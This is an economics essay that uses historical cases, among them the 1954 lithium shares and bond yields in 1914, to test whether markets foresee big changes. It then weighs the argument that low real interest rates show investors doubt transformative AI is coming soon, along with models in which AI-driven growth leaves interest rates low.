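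The memorandum is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the evidence from old newspapers. A share in the Lithium Corporation cost 5.125 dollars at the end of 1953, 8.875 on the last trading day before the test and 28.75 at the end of 1954. It gained 461% in 1954, while shares in producers of the other three metals gained between 61% and 64%. The company's sales then almost quadrupled between 1954 and 1956, so the buyers had good reason to be optimistic. The price of lithium itself was a much weaker signal, rising from 1,870 to 2,200 dollars a tonne in 1954, still below its 1952 level.

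Alchian recalled writing the memorandum in January, after the shares had climbed to about 13 dollars in December, but they did not reach that price until late March. In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) therefore tested the last five months of 1953 with an event study, which compares price changes around dated news with price changes at other times. The shares rose by more than 20% in those months. Compared with an average week between January and July 1953, the gain was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. The result was weaker when the comparison period ended a month earlier, and when the period also included most of 1954, the gain was not significant until late March.

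This fragility is not surprising, because in the first seven months of 1953 the shares typically moved by about 4.4% a week independently of the wider market. Random moves of that size would add up to about 20% over five months. The evidence became strong only in 1954, when the secret was already leaking. On 28 January the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport.

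Even so, the inference was sound, and Alchian had several advantages. The test was only weeks or months away, so buyers did not have to wait long to profit. The Lithium Corporation specialised in the right metal, whereas DuPont and Monsanto made so many products that news about one product would hardly have moved their shares. Some people in the government and at its suppliers also knew which metal the government was buying. Newhard suspects that insiders were trading, and notes that the leading court ruling against insider trading came only in 1966.

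Alchian's question was also unusually narrow. He already knew that the government was building a hydrogen bomb and used the market only to choose among four metals. Someone who had never heard of the bomb might have attributed the rise to growing sales of lithium grease and ceramics.

### Government bonds in the summer of 1914

Five weeks passed between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and the outbreak of a general European war. *Earning from History* (Ferguson 2008) gives the main governments' bond yields during those weeks, in per cent.

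| Government | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Three weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, British government bonds cost slightly more than they had before it. These bonds, called consols, paid 2.50 pounds a year indefinitely, so a yield of 3.29% meant a price of about 76 pounds. By 31 July the price had dropped to about 70 pounds. The London Stock Exchange closed that day and did not reopen until January 1915. Some investors kept trading in the street, and by the end of the year consols had lost 9.3% and Austrian bonds 23%. An investor who kept British government bonds until 1920 lost 46% after inflation, even counting the interest.

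Before the First World War, *The Economist* thought it obvious that a major conflict would force governments to borrow heavily and drive up interest rates, according to Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*. Investors could also sell freely until the last week of July 1914. But they had no reason to expect this crisis to end differently from earlier ones. Disputes over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous decade had ended without a general war, and the London bond market had barely reacted to them.

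Ferguson argues that the war surprised well-informed people because it was unlikely at the time, whatever historians have since written about its long-term causes. Easy money may also have made investors complacent. We cannot tell from yields whether investors were complacent or slightly worried, because yields would have looked much the same either way. If investors had put the chance of war at 5% and expected it to cost holders of consols 46%, the price should have dropped by 2.3%, raising the yield by only eight basis points. Consol yields had moved by five basis points in a single quiet week in June. A 25% chance of war should have added more than 40 basis points, so it is fairly safe to conclude that few investors thought war was that likely.

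Austrian yields did rise early, by 29 basis points in the week to 17 July, before Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July. Perhaps some bankers in Vienna had an idea of what their government was planning. But even a small war against Serbia would have been bad for Austrian bonds, so the rise need not mean that anyone foresaw the larger war.

Investors were quicker to react before the Second World War. German bonds began falling in London almost as soon as Hitler took office in January 1933, and French bonds followed in 1935. By then investors remembered their losses after 1914, and Hitler was openly breaking treaties. Ferguson acknowledges that defaults and restrictions on moving money abroad also affected bond prices in the 1930s, so these falls do not measure the fear of war precisely.

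### Bonds bought before the inflation of the 1970s

In 1937 John Maynard Keynes listed some matters for which nobody could calculate a probability, including the prospect of a European war and "the rate of interest twenty years hence". Anyone who buys a 20-year bond has to take a view on that rate.

In 1963 long-term US government bonds yielded about 4%. Consumer prices had been rising by little more than 1% a year, so buyers could reasonably expect a real return of almost 3%. Prices then more than tripled over the next 20 years. A person who lent the government 100 dollars in 1963 received four dollars a year and got the 100 dollars back in 1983. Together, those payments bought about as much as 83 dollars had bought in 1963.

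If buyers had known that inflation would average about 6% and still wanted a 3% real return, they would have paid only about 54 dollars for that bond. The price was nearly twice what perfect foresight would have justified. Yields rose only as inflation did. Lansing (2005) notes in *Inflation-Induced Valuation Errors in the Stock Market* that inflation began to climb in the mid-1960s. The ten-year yield averaged 4.3% in 1965, 6.7% in 1969 and 7.6% in 1974, when consumer prices rose by 11%.

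Bond traders knew that inflation would hurt them, but in 1963 they had little evidence that it was coming. Many of the events usually used to explain it, including heavy spending on the Vietnam War, the end of the dollar's link to gold in 1971 and the oil embargo of 1973, had not happened yet. No one had the kind of knowledge that a lithium salesman had in 1953. A trader who did foresee high inflation would also have had to bet against bonds for several years before yields rose much.

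An observer in 1963 could not have separated expected inflation from the real return in a 4% Treasury yield, because the Treasury did not sell inflation-protected securities (TIPS) until 1997.

### Did share prices foresee the computer age?

The value of the US stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for a decade. Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic argued in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001) that investors had correctly foreseen the computer revolution. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and on their account investors realised that computers would make existing companies' equipment and methods obsolete and that young companies would get most of the gains. The market fell on this good news for the economy because those young companies were not yet listed or did not yet exist.

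Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that share prices fell most in 1973 and 1974 in the industries that relied most on information technology, and that households saved less, as they might if they expected to become richer. The paper also reports that when the market recovered, companies already listed on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996. According to Trehan (2000), in *Evaluating the Stock Market*, companies that existed in 1972 never fully regained their value relative to GDP.

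That last finding is weaker than it looks, because old companies' share of the market's value usually falls as new companies join. In Jovanovic's figures, the share held by companies that joined before 1935 fell by 2.2% a year until the early 1970s and by 3.4% a year after that, so only the difference could be due to computers.

A more serious objection is that companies kept investing. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q* (Peralta-Alva, 2005) tests the theory with a model of the whole economy. Tobin's q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their buildings and machines, fell by half in 1973 and 1974. In the model, investors learn in 1974 that a better kind of machine will arrive in 1984. If the news makes an existing factory worth less than it costs to build, nobody builds another until 1984, and wear and tear shrinks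 the stock of factories and machines by about 5% a year, or 40% over the decade. The actual stock grew by 27%, so in this model news about a future technology cannot explain the crash.

Peralta-Alva then assumed that the better technology arrived at once. The model could match the fall in share prices, but only by predicting an investment boom when the economy was stagnating. When the model also included the slowdown from the 1970s in the productivity of older methods, it fitted output and investment much better but explained only a 20% fall in q.

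The model assumes perfect competition, so established companies have no monopoly profits to lose to newcomers. But Peralta-Alva notes that industries became, if anything, more concentrated between 1974 and 1984, which is hard to reconcile with newcomers quickly destroying established companies' market power.

Oil prices also soared in 1973. Jovanovic rejects them as the cause because oil was a small share of companies' costs and oil-intensive industries fell no more than others. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, propose instead that expensive energy made existing machines obsolete because companies switched to ones that used less. This switch explains a third of the fall in q, or more than half once they include government subsidies for the new equipment. How far an industry's energy use fell after the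 crisis also helps to explain how much market value it lost.

Inflation may have misled investors as well. Modigliani and Cohn (1979), in *Inflation, Rational Valuation and the Market*, argued that shareholders compared companies' earnings with ordinary interest rates when they should have used real ones. Suppose a company earns five dollars a share and investors want a real return of 5%, so the share is worth 100 dollars. If inflation rises from zero to 5%, the ordinary interest rate rises to about 10%, but the company's earnings should also grow with prices. An investor who accounts for the higher interest rate but not the growth in earnings will pay only 50 dollars. *Inflation Illusion and Stock Prices* attributes almost 80% of the variation over time in the stock market's mispricing to the level of inflation.

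Computers may well have played some part in the crash, but these rival explanations make it hard to say how large a part. Even if Hobijn and Jovanovic are right, an investor in 1974 could hardly have recognised the crash as a forecast of the computer age, since oil, inflation and a recession were all more obvious causes. In other technological revolutions the share prices of innovating companies have surged first, so it was unclear even whether a coming revolution should raise or lower prices. A trader who understood what was coming could have sold shares in the old companies but could not have bought Microsoft, which was founded in 1975 and did not sell shares to the public until 1986.

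## The argument from low real interest rates to distant transformative AI

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI would raise long-term real interest rates, whether people expected rapid growth or human extinction. They chose this measure over share prices because rapid growth might raise the profits of AI companies, while extinction would make every share worthless.

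People who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead, have less reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more, and real interest rates rise. Yet the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, after dipping below zero earlier that year. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond that yielded −2.4%, so a buyer who paid 100 pounds could expect to get back about 30 after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make money.

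Their essay of January 2023 became an academic paper that November, and they revised it in June 2026.

### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

Suppose a household will spend 50,000 dollars this year and 65,000 next year. If it lends a dollar, it gives up spending now for extra spending next year, when it will already have more. Economists often assume log utility, which means that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends. An extra dollar next year is then worth only 50/65 as much as one this year, or about 77 cents. If the household also discounts next year's spending by about 1% because it comes later, it will lend a dollar only if it gets back at least about 1.31 dollars.

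More generally, economists assume that the value of an extra dollar to someone who spends C is proportional to C^(−1/σ). Here σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move consumption between now and later when interest rates change. If consumption grows at the rate g and ρ measures impatience, lending is just worthwhile when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^(1/σ)

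For small rates this is approximately the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Chow and colleagues set σ to 1, which gives log utility, and ρ to 0.01. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, implies 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even if σ is 2, meaning that people mind uneven consumption relatively little, 30% growth implies a rate of 16%. The highest real rate in the data that accompanied the original essay was below 5%.

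The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and otherwise everyone's income will stay the same. Someone who borrows ten dollars at zero interest has to repay only if humanity survives, so the expected repayment is five dollars. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

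Uncertainty about growth pulls the other way, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. In ordinary times this last term is negligible. If growth typically misses its average by two percentage points and σ is 1, the term lowers the rate by only 0.02 points. If it typically misses by 30 points, the term lowers the rate by 4.5.

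Companies' demand for funds should also push rates up. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that AI would probably lead companies to invest more and households to save less, since they would expect higher wages. Barr had already raised a personal estimate of the natural rate slightly for this reason, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*

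Chow and colleagues find the same link between growth and rates in models where households cannot borrow freely and in models where each generation lives for a limited time. Other economists have described conditions under which rates would not rise. Nicholas Decker, for example, argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that they would not if better goods keep future money valuable.

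### What a yield can rule out

Investors are uncertain whether transformative AI will come, so a bond's price reflects an average over different futures. For example, suppose a bond pays 100 dollars, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1% a year for all 30 years. With it, consumption grows by 1% a year for the first ten years and 30% a year after that. Buyers have log utility and discount future utility at a rate ρ of 1% a year.

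Without transformative AI the real rate is 2% in every year, so the bond is worth 100 × e^(−0.6), or 54.88 dollars. (The exponent is 30 years at 2%. This is continuous compounding, which keeps the arithmetic short. Converted to annual compounding, the yields below would be less than a tenth of a point higher, except in the last row, where 9.6% would become about 10%.) With transformative AI, the exponent is 0.3 for 30 years of impatience, 0.1 for ten years of slow growth and 6 for 20 years of fast growth. The bond is then worth 100 × e^(−6.4), or 17 cents, because people who have become hundreds of times richer hardly value another 100 dollars. If buyers think transformative AI has a probability p, they will pay

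price = (1 − p) × 54.88 + p × 0.17

| Probability of transformative AI | Price of the bond | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $54.88 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $49.41 | 2.35% |
| 20% | $43.94 | 2.7% |
| 50% | $27.52 | 4.3% |
| 90% | $5.64 | 9.6% |

Because 17 cents is so small next to 54.88 dollars, the price is roughly 54.88 dollars multiplied by one minus the probability of transformative AI. A 10% probability lowers the price by about 10%, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield when spread over 30 years.

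A low yield is therefore strong evidence against investors having high confidence in near-term transformative AI, but only weak evidence against their giving it a modest chance. A 90% chance would add 7.6 points to the yield, so the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022 would have had to be about −6% without any prospect of AI, which is implausible. With a 20% chance, the yield without AI would have had to be about 0.9%, which is quite possible.

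If the feared outcome is extinction, the bond is worth nothing instead of 17 cents, which barely changes the table. The argument can therefore ignore whether AI turns out well. For the same reason, an observer could not tell from a 30-year yield whether investors expected riches or extinction.

A long bond's yield also gives little information about the date. If growth had a 10% chance of jumping in year 25 instead of year ten, the yield would be 2.27%, almost the same as before. Shorter bonds are more informative about the near future. If growth had a 10% chance of jumping in year five, the ten-year yield would rise by 0.8 points and the 30-year yield by only 0.35.

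In a more detailed calculation of this kind, Chow and colleagues based the yearly chance of transformative AI on Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, starting at 2% and rising to 4% after 2036. They assumed that transformative AI would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth, and that without it the economy would keep growing by 1.8% a year. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's forecast. Raising the chance of extinction, given transformative AI, from zero to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

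| Probability of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

They inferred that investors were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years and expected transformative AI later than Cotra did. The evidence that investors rejected the shortest timelines is strong, provided that the link between growth and rates holds, because an extra 6.5 or 13 points would have been impossible to miss. They also checked whether fear of stagnation could hide an expectation of transformative AI. Even with a 20% chance that growth would stop by 2053, Cotra's forecast added 2.1 points to real rates.

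The model is much less useful for judging modest probabilities. It predicted a rate of 2.8% without transformative AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. That error of 1.2 percentage points is larger than the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues reply that simple models are known to overstate the level of rates, and that the useful number is the difference between the predictions with and without transformative AI. But observers see only the yield in a world where transformative AI is already possible, so they cannot measure that difference.

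### Whether real rates follow expected growth

The argument also depends on real rates rising with expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They acknowledge that the observations overlap, since growth from 2000 to 2010 is mostly the same as growth from 2001 to 2011, and that the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together.

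For their 2023 paper, they added professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries, and subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk from its bond yields. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Individual estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point.

If that half-point figure held for much larger changes, 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 17%, much lower than 31% but still unmistakable. However, the main tests leave out cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point from one survey to the next, and transformative AI would change it by more than 50 times that much. Changes in expected growth were linked to changes in real rates in these data, but explained at most 10% of their variation.

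There is less evidence about extinction. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. But as Chow and colleagues note, lower saving by a few individuals need not move a whole country's interest rate. Evidence from the Cold War is more relevant but confusing. The 2023 essay reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less, whereas the paper reports that some of the same research linked higher perceived risk to higher saving, and that a comparison of 19 countries linked it to lower saving.

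#### Studies that find little or no link

Several economists have found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list work by James Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Claudio Borio and colleagues (2017), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), and Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues (2024). They attribute the difference to these studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, other ways of estimating expected inflation, or both.

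Chow and colleagues object that most earlier researchers estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, so a forecast based only on past inflation would have been similar for the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%, which means this method would have put the real rate about one percentage point too low. Very old bonds create another problem because governments sometimes defaulted on them. Paul Schmelzing's historical series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic wars, but lenders may have feared that they would not be repaid.

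Short-term rates can also hide the relationship, because central banks raise them to slow the economy. When they do, high real rates coincide with low growth, even if expectations of faster growth would raise rates over 20 years.

These are good reasons to prefer inflation-linked bonds, but their history is short. The American data begin in 1999 and the British in 1985, so they cover only a few separate decades. Growth and real rates both drifted down over much of that time, so they would look related even if neither caused the other. Population ageing, for example, could have lowered both.

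The paper's comparison of changes in forecasts partly avoids this problem. Testing how rates respond to news of valuable patents would go further, because such news should raise expected growth without affecting rates in other ways, but that test was unfinished in the November 2023 draft. Chow and colleagues also suggest studying economies whose growth has varied far more, such as China's, though it would be difficult to find a credible measure of real rates there.

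### Betting that the market is wrong

Chow and colleagues think that people with short timelines should probably lengthen them in response to low rates. Besides the lithium shares that Armen Alchian studied, they cite the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, after which share prices seemed to identify the responsible company before any definitive information was public. In both cases investors had to pick one company out of a few and could expect an answer soon. Neither is much of a test of whether bond traders can foresee a change in the world economy decades ahead.

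One reader replied to the essay that almost no traders have estimated the probability of transformative AI, so prices cannot reflect one. Others found this hard to believe, given how much attention AI was already getting. When the discussion turned to Covid-19, one participant recalled friends stocking up on supplies in early February 2020, while the American stock market began to crash only on 20 February. Another answered that investors had sensibly waited for evidence that the virus was spreading outside China. 21 February was the first day on which at least three other countries each reported ten or more new cases.

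If bond traders treat AI the way share traders may have treated the virus, yields will rise only once growth is visibly speeding up. The market could then be rational and still give almost no warning.

One option the essay suggests for people still convinced that the market is wrong is to sell long-term government bonds short, as a bet that real rates will rise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about making such a bet. Investors can also buy a fund that does the selling for them.

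The potential gain depends on a bond's duration, roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one point. Chow and colleagues describe a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20 years, which would lose about 60% if yields rose by three points. This method is accurate only for small changes in yield, and a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about 45% after a three-point rise.

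They applied the same method to the whole market for US government debt. Private investors held about 17 trillion dollars of it, with an average duration of four years, so a three-point rise in interest rates would wipe out about 2 trillion dollars. Slightly more than half of this sensitivity came from bonds with more than ten years to run. Counting only those bonds and rounding down, they concluded that about 1 trillion dollars was at stake.

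Bondholders as a group would lose that trillion, which is much more than any trader could gain. Selling enough bonds would push yields up and make the remaining sales less profitable. Sellers would also risk being right too early or never being paid, as described earlier.

The other course is to borrow at a fixed rate and spend the money now, as philanthropists could do to pay for AI safety research. This does not depend on other investors changing their minds. A lender who expects normal growth charges a normal rate, and a borrower who is right about AI will either repay the loan out of enormous wealth or, if AI causes human extinction, never have to repay it. But few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government, and anyone who is wrong has to repay the debt from an ordinary income.

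So far, betting on higher rates would have paid off. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 2.95% on 24 September 2026, according to *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026). That rise would cut the price of a bond with a 20-year duration by about a quarter, before interest and fees. Investors who sold in 2022 because they expected transformative AI were right that yields would rise, but that doesn't show they were right about the reason.

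### Real yields in 2026

Real yields are high by recent standards. On 20 August 2026 the Treasury auctioned 30-year TIPS at a yield of 2.973%. The yield at such an auction was last higher in October 2001, when it was 3.465%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

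In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues fitted a line to historical data that gives a crude way to translate such a yield into growth. It predicted growth over the next decade of 2.6% a year for the United States, where the ten-year real rate was 1.6%, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%. On the line through those two points, today's American yield implies growth of about 4% a year. They warned at the time against taking the line seriously, but the evidence has moved a long way since then. The method they used to argue that investors expected nothing unusual would now imply a decade of growth about as fast as the late 1990s.

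Expected growth is only one possible cause of changes in real rates. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, separate these changes into changes in expected growth, in risk, and in how heavily people discount the future for other reasons. Tipswatch attributes most of this year's increase to an inflation shock. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that the natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They find that news about government borrowing accounts for about a fifth of the increase and that news about AI does not explain it. Their data end in September 2025, before the latest rise.

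Today's yield is therefore hard to convert into a probability, because the answer in the example above depends on what the yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI. If that yield were 1.5%, a 30-year yield of 2.95% would imply a probability of about 35%. If it were 2%, the probability would be about 25%. If it were 2.8%, as Chow and colleagues' own model predicts, the probability would be about 4%. All three baselines are reasonable, and economists have no agreed way to choose among them.

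Halperin still thinks that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), he said the 30-year real yield, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said it would be far higher if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to central banks' efforts to control inflation. He considers a rapid acceleration possible in the longer run if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

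Halperin's conclusion is also narrower than the one the essay is best known for. He argues that growth of 30%, or even 10%, would raise interest rates a great deal, so current yields are evidence against it happening soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect. If interest rates rise by about half a point for each point of growth, as in the 2023 paper, even certainty that growth would rise from 2% to 5% would add only about 1.6 points to real rates. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

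## Why faster growth from AI might leave interest rates low

A low yield is evidence against transformative AI only if investors who expected it would have pushed yields up. The Ramsey rule implies that they would, because people who expect to be richer save less. But several economists have built models in which growth accelerates while safe interest rates fall or hardly move. Some include in their models the fear that AI will go badly, or a divide between people who own capital and people who live on wages. Others question whether government bonds are as safe as the rule assumes, or whether money matters less to people who have more of it.

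### Uncertainty about growth

Suppose a household spends 50,000 dollars this year and has an even chance of spending 25,000 or 75,000 next year. With log utility, an extra dollar next year would be worth twice as much as one today in the bad case and two thirds as much in the good case, which averages to a third more. The household would lend even at a negative interest rate, although its expected spending is the same in both years.

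The last term of the extended Ramsey rule accounts for this:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

One extra point of growth adds 1/σ points to the rate. To cancel that, the variance has to rise by 2σ × 0.01. If σ is 1, growth would have to miss its average by about 14 percentage points in a typical year, instead of the usual two. (The formula measures growth as the change in the logarithm of consumption.)

Few people expect AI to make growth swing that wildly from year to year. People are more unsure what growth will average over the coming decades, and this matters much more for a long bond because yearly errors tend to cancel out, while an error in the average accumulates. If growth settles at a constant but unknown rate, this uncertainty lowers the yield on a T-year bond by T × s²/(2σ²), where s is the typical error in the guess. For a 30-year bond and a σ of 1, a typical error of 2.6 percentage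 points is enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of growth on the yield.

This explanation works only if investors think growth could turn out badly. If they expect annual growth to average 3%, with a typical error of 2.6 points in that average, there is about a one-in-eight chance that people will be poorer in 30 years than today. Chow and colleagues point out that news which raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none must raise the interest rate. So investors who are unsure only whether AI will make them slightly or enormously richer have no reason to accept a lower yield than before.

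Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use technology companies' investment spending to infer expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, the Ramsey rule alone would have added five points at their σ of 1, so risk offsets about nine tenths of the increase. This is partly because their model lets people dislike risk more than they dislike uneven spending over time, whereas the formula above uses σ for both.

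Half a point is well within the normal movement of bond yields, so even 7% growth, not just the 5% Halperin mentioned, could go unnoticed.

Andrews and Farboodi provide some evidence that uncertainty played little part in the fall in yields around AI model releases. They used a simplified economic model to separate the effect of uncertainty from those of expected growth and extreme outcomes. However, their model has a single representative investor, so it cannot capture fears specific to one group of people.

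### Workers without shares

A country's average income can rise sharply while most of its workers become poorer. Caleb Maresca's 2026 model starts from this possibility, and in it the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who depend on wages and cannot buy risky assets save desperately to protect their purchasing power. They put the money into safe bonds, and the extra lending pushes the rate down.

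A simplified example shows how a small risk of losing income can keep interest rates low. Suppose a worker with log utility expects her pay to grow by 2% a year, so she wants about 3% interest to lend. If she also sees a 3% chance each year that AI will halve her pay, she will lend at zero interest. A shareholder who confidently expects to be 11% richer next year would want 12%. Shareholders would borrow from workers at any rate in between, but if they can borrow only so much, workers must put the rest of their savings elsewhere, and the safe rate falls until they no longer want to save more.

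According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the model also raises the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, from 6% to more than 20%. The model therefore depends heavily on workers being unable to buy shares. A worker who could buy them would earn far more than she would on bonds, and would be partly insured against losing her job to AI, since shares would do well in the futures where that happened.

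Chow and colleagues considered people who cannot insure themselves against losing income. In the simplest such model, the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − γ

where γ depends on the risk facing the person who is keenest to save. If that risk has nothing to do with growth, γ lowers the level of interest rates, but an extra point of growth still adds as much as before. In Maresca's model, the source of the growth also threatens the savers' wages, so γ rises too. With a σ of 1, moving from 2% to 11% growth adds nine points, and γ has to rise by more than nine for the rate to fall. The worker in the example shows that this is possible, but only if people like her, and not shareholders, set the price of bonds.

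The asset manager PIMCO takes a similar view of the real economy. It contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, which made workers more productive and raised incomes widely. PIMCO reads current share prices as a sign that a small group of capital owners will take most of the gains this time, and that workers at risk of losing their jobs may save more as a precaution.

### A race to own capital

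Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and that households get control of the AI workers according to how much capital they own on that day. The share going to a household with capital k, when the average is K, is proportional to

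(k/K)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than the others gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2 it gets 21% more, and if λ is 4 it gets 46% more.

Everyone therefore has a reason to buy capital before AI arrives. Extra saving usually lowers interest rates, and in this model it does lower what machines and buildings earn in ordinary use. But a bond gives its owner no claim on AI labour, so it has to pay more interest to compensate. Suppose capital earns 4% a year, and there is a 3% chance that AI will arrive next year and give owners labour worth three dollars for every dollar of capital. Leaving risk aside, 100 dollars of capital would earn an average of 13 dollars, which is 4 dollars of ordinary earnings plus 3% of 300, so lenders would want at least about 13% interest.

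Maresca took the probabilities of AI's arrival from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the forecasting website Metaculus, and assumed 30% productivity growth afterwards. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when λ is zero. Maresca compares the contest to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves more to get ahead, but since the others do the same, they all spend less and none gets ahead.

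The two models differ mainly in who can own capital. In the 2025 model anyone can compete to accumulate it, whereas in the 2026 model workers can hold only bonds. Blockworks reports that Maresca regards the models as the two ends of the theoretical range. That range is very wide, and an observer cannot tell from a 3% yield whether investors expect nothing unusual or the two effects are cancelling each other out.

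The 2025 result also depends on λ, which nobody can measure yet. If a government taxed AI profits and shared them out, λ would be close to zero. Investors who expected that would have little reason to race to build up wealth.

### The savings of the rich

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes a savings glut, in which interest rates are low because people want to save more than borrowers can easily use. Workers in the model own no assets and spend their wages. Owners of capital value wealth for its own sake, and save more as they get richer. Data centres do work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to owners, who then accept a lower return on their growing wealth. The long-run real interest rate is

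r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth in itself. If θ is zero, the rate equals ρ however rich they become.

In Caballero's illustrative example, the interest rate starts at about 3.0%, rises, and then falls to about 2.6%, by which point the economy has a third more capital. The rate rises at first because investors are too optimistic. They expect capital to earn an extra 5% a year, and their spending on data centres drives up the cost of borrowing. Their optimism fades as results come in. If it takes 20 years to halve, companies build enough for the economy to settle at the lower rate. If it halves in a year, the boom collapses and the rate returns to 3.0%.

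The yield on a 30-year bond could barely change even if real rates rose and then fell. If the real rate were 4.5% for ten years and 2.6% for the next 20, the average would be 3.2%, close to the starting rate of 3.0%.

There is good evidence that rich people save more. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2022) describes research by Ludwig Straub, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who found that the top-earning tenth of Americans saved a much larger share of their income than everyone else, and that the gap was growing. They used this to explain why interest rates had stayed low even as the baby boomers began to retire. Real yields have since risen sharply, so the savings of the rich evidently weren't enough to keep them low.

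Caballero also compares two economies that have stopped growing, one richer than the other. While owners' consumption is still rising, its growth rate is added to the interest rate, much as in the Ramsey rule. The model can explain low rates after an AI boom, but it doesn't show that rates would be low during decades of 10% or 30% growth.

### Safer government debt

The Ramsey rule applies to loans that the borrower is certain to repay in full. Treasury bonds are close to this, but their holders still worry that a heavily indebted government might let inflation erode what it owes them. If AI improved public finances, that worry would ease, and yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth.

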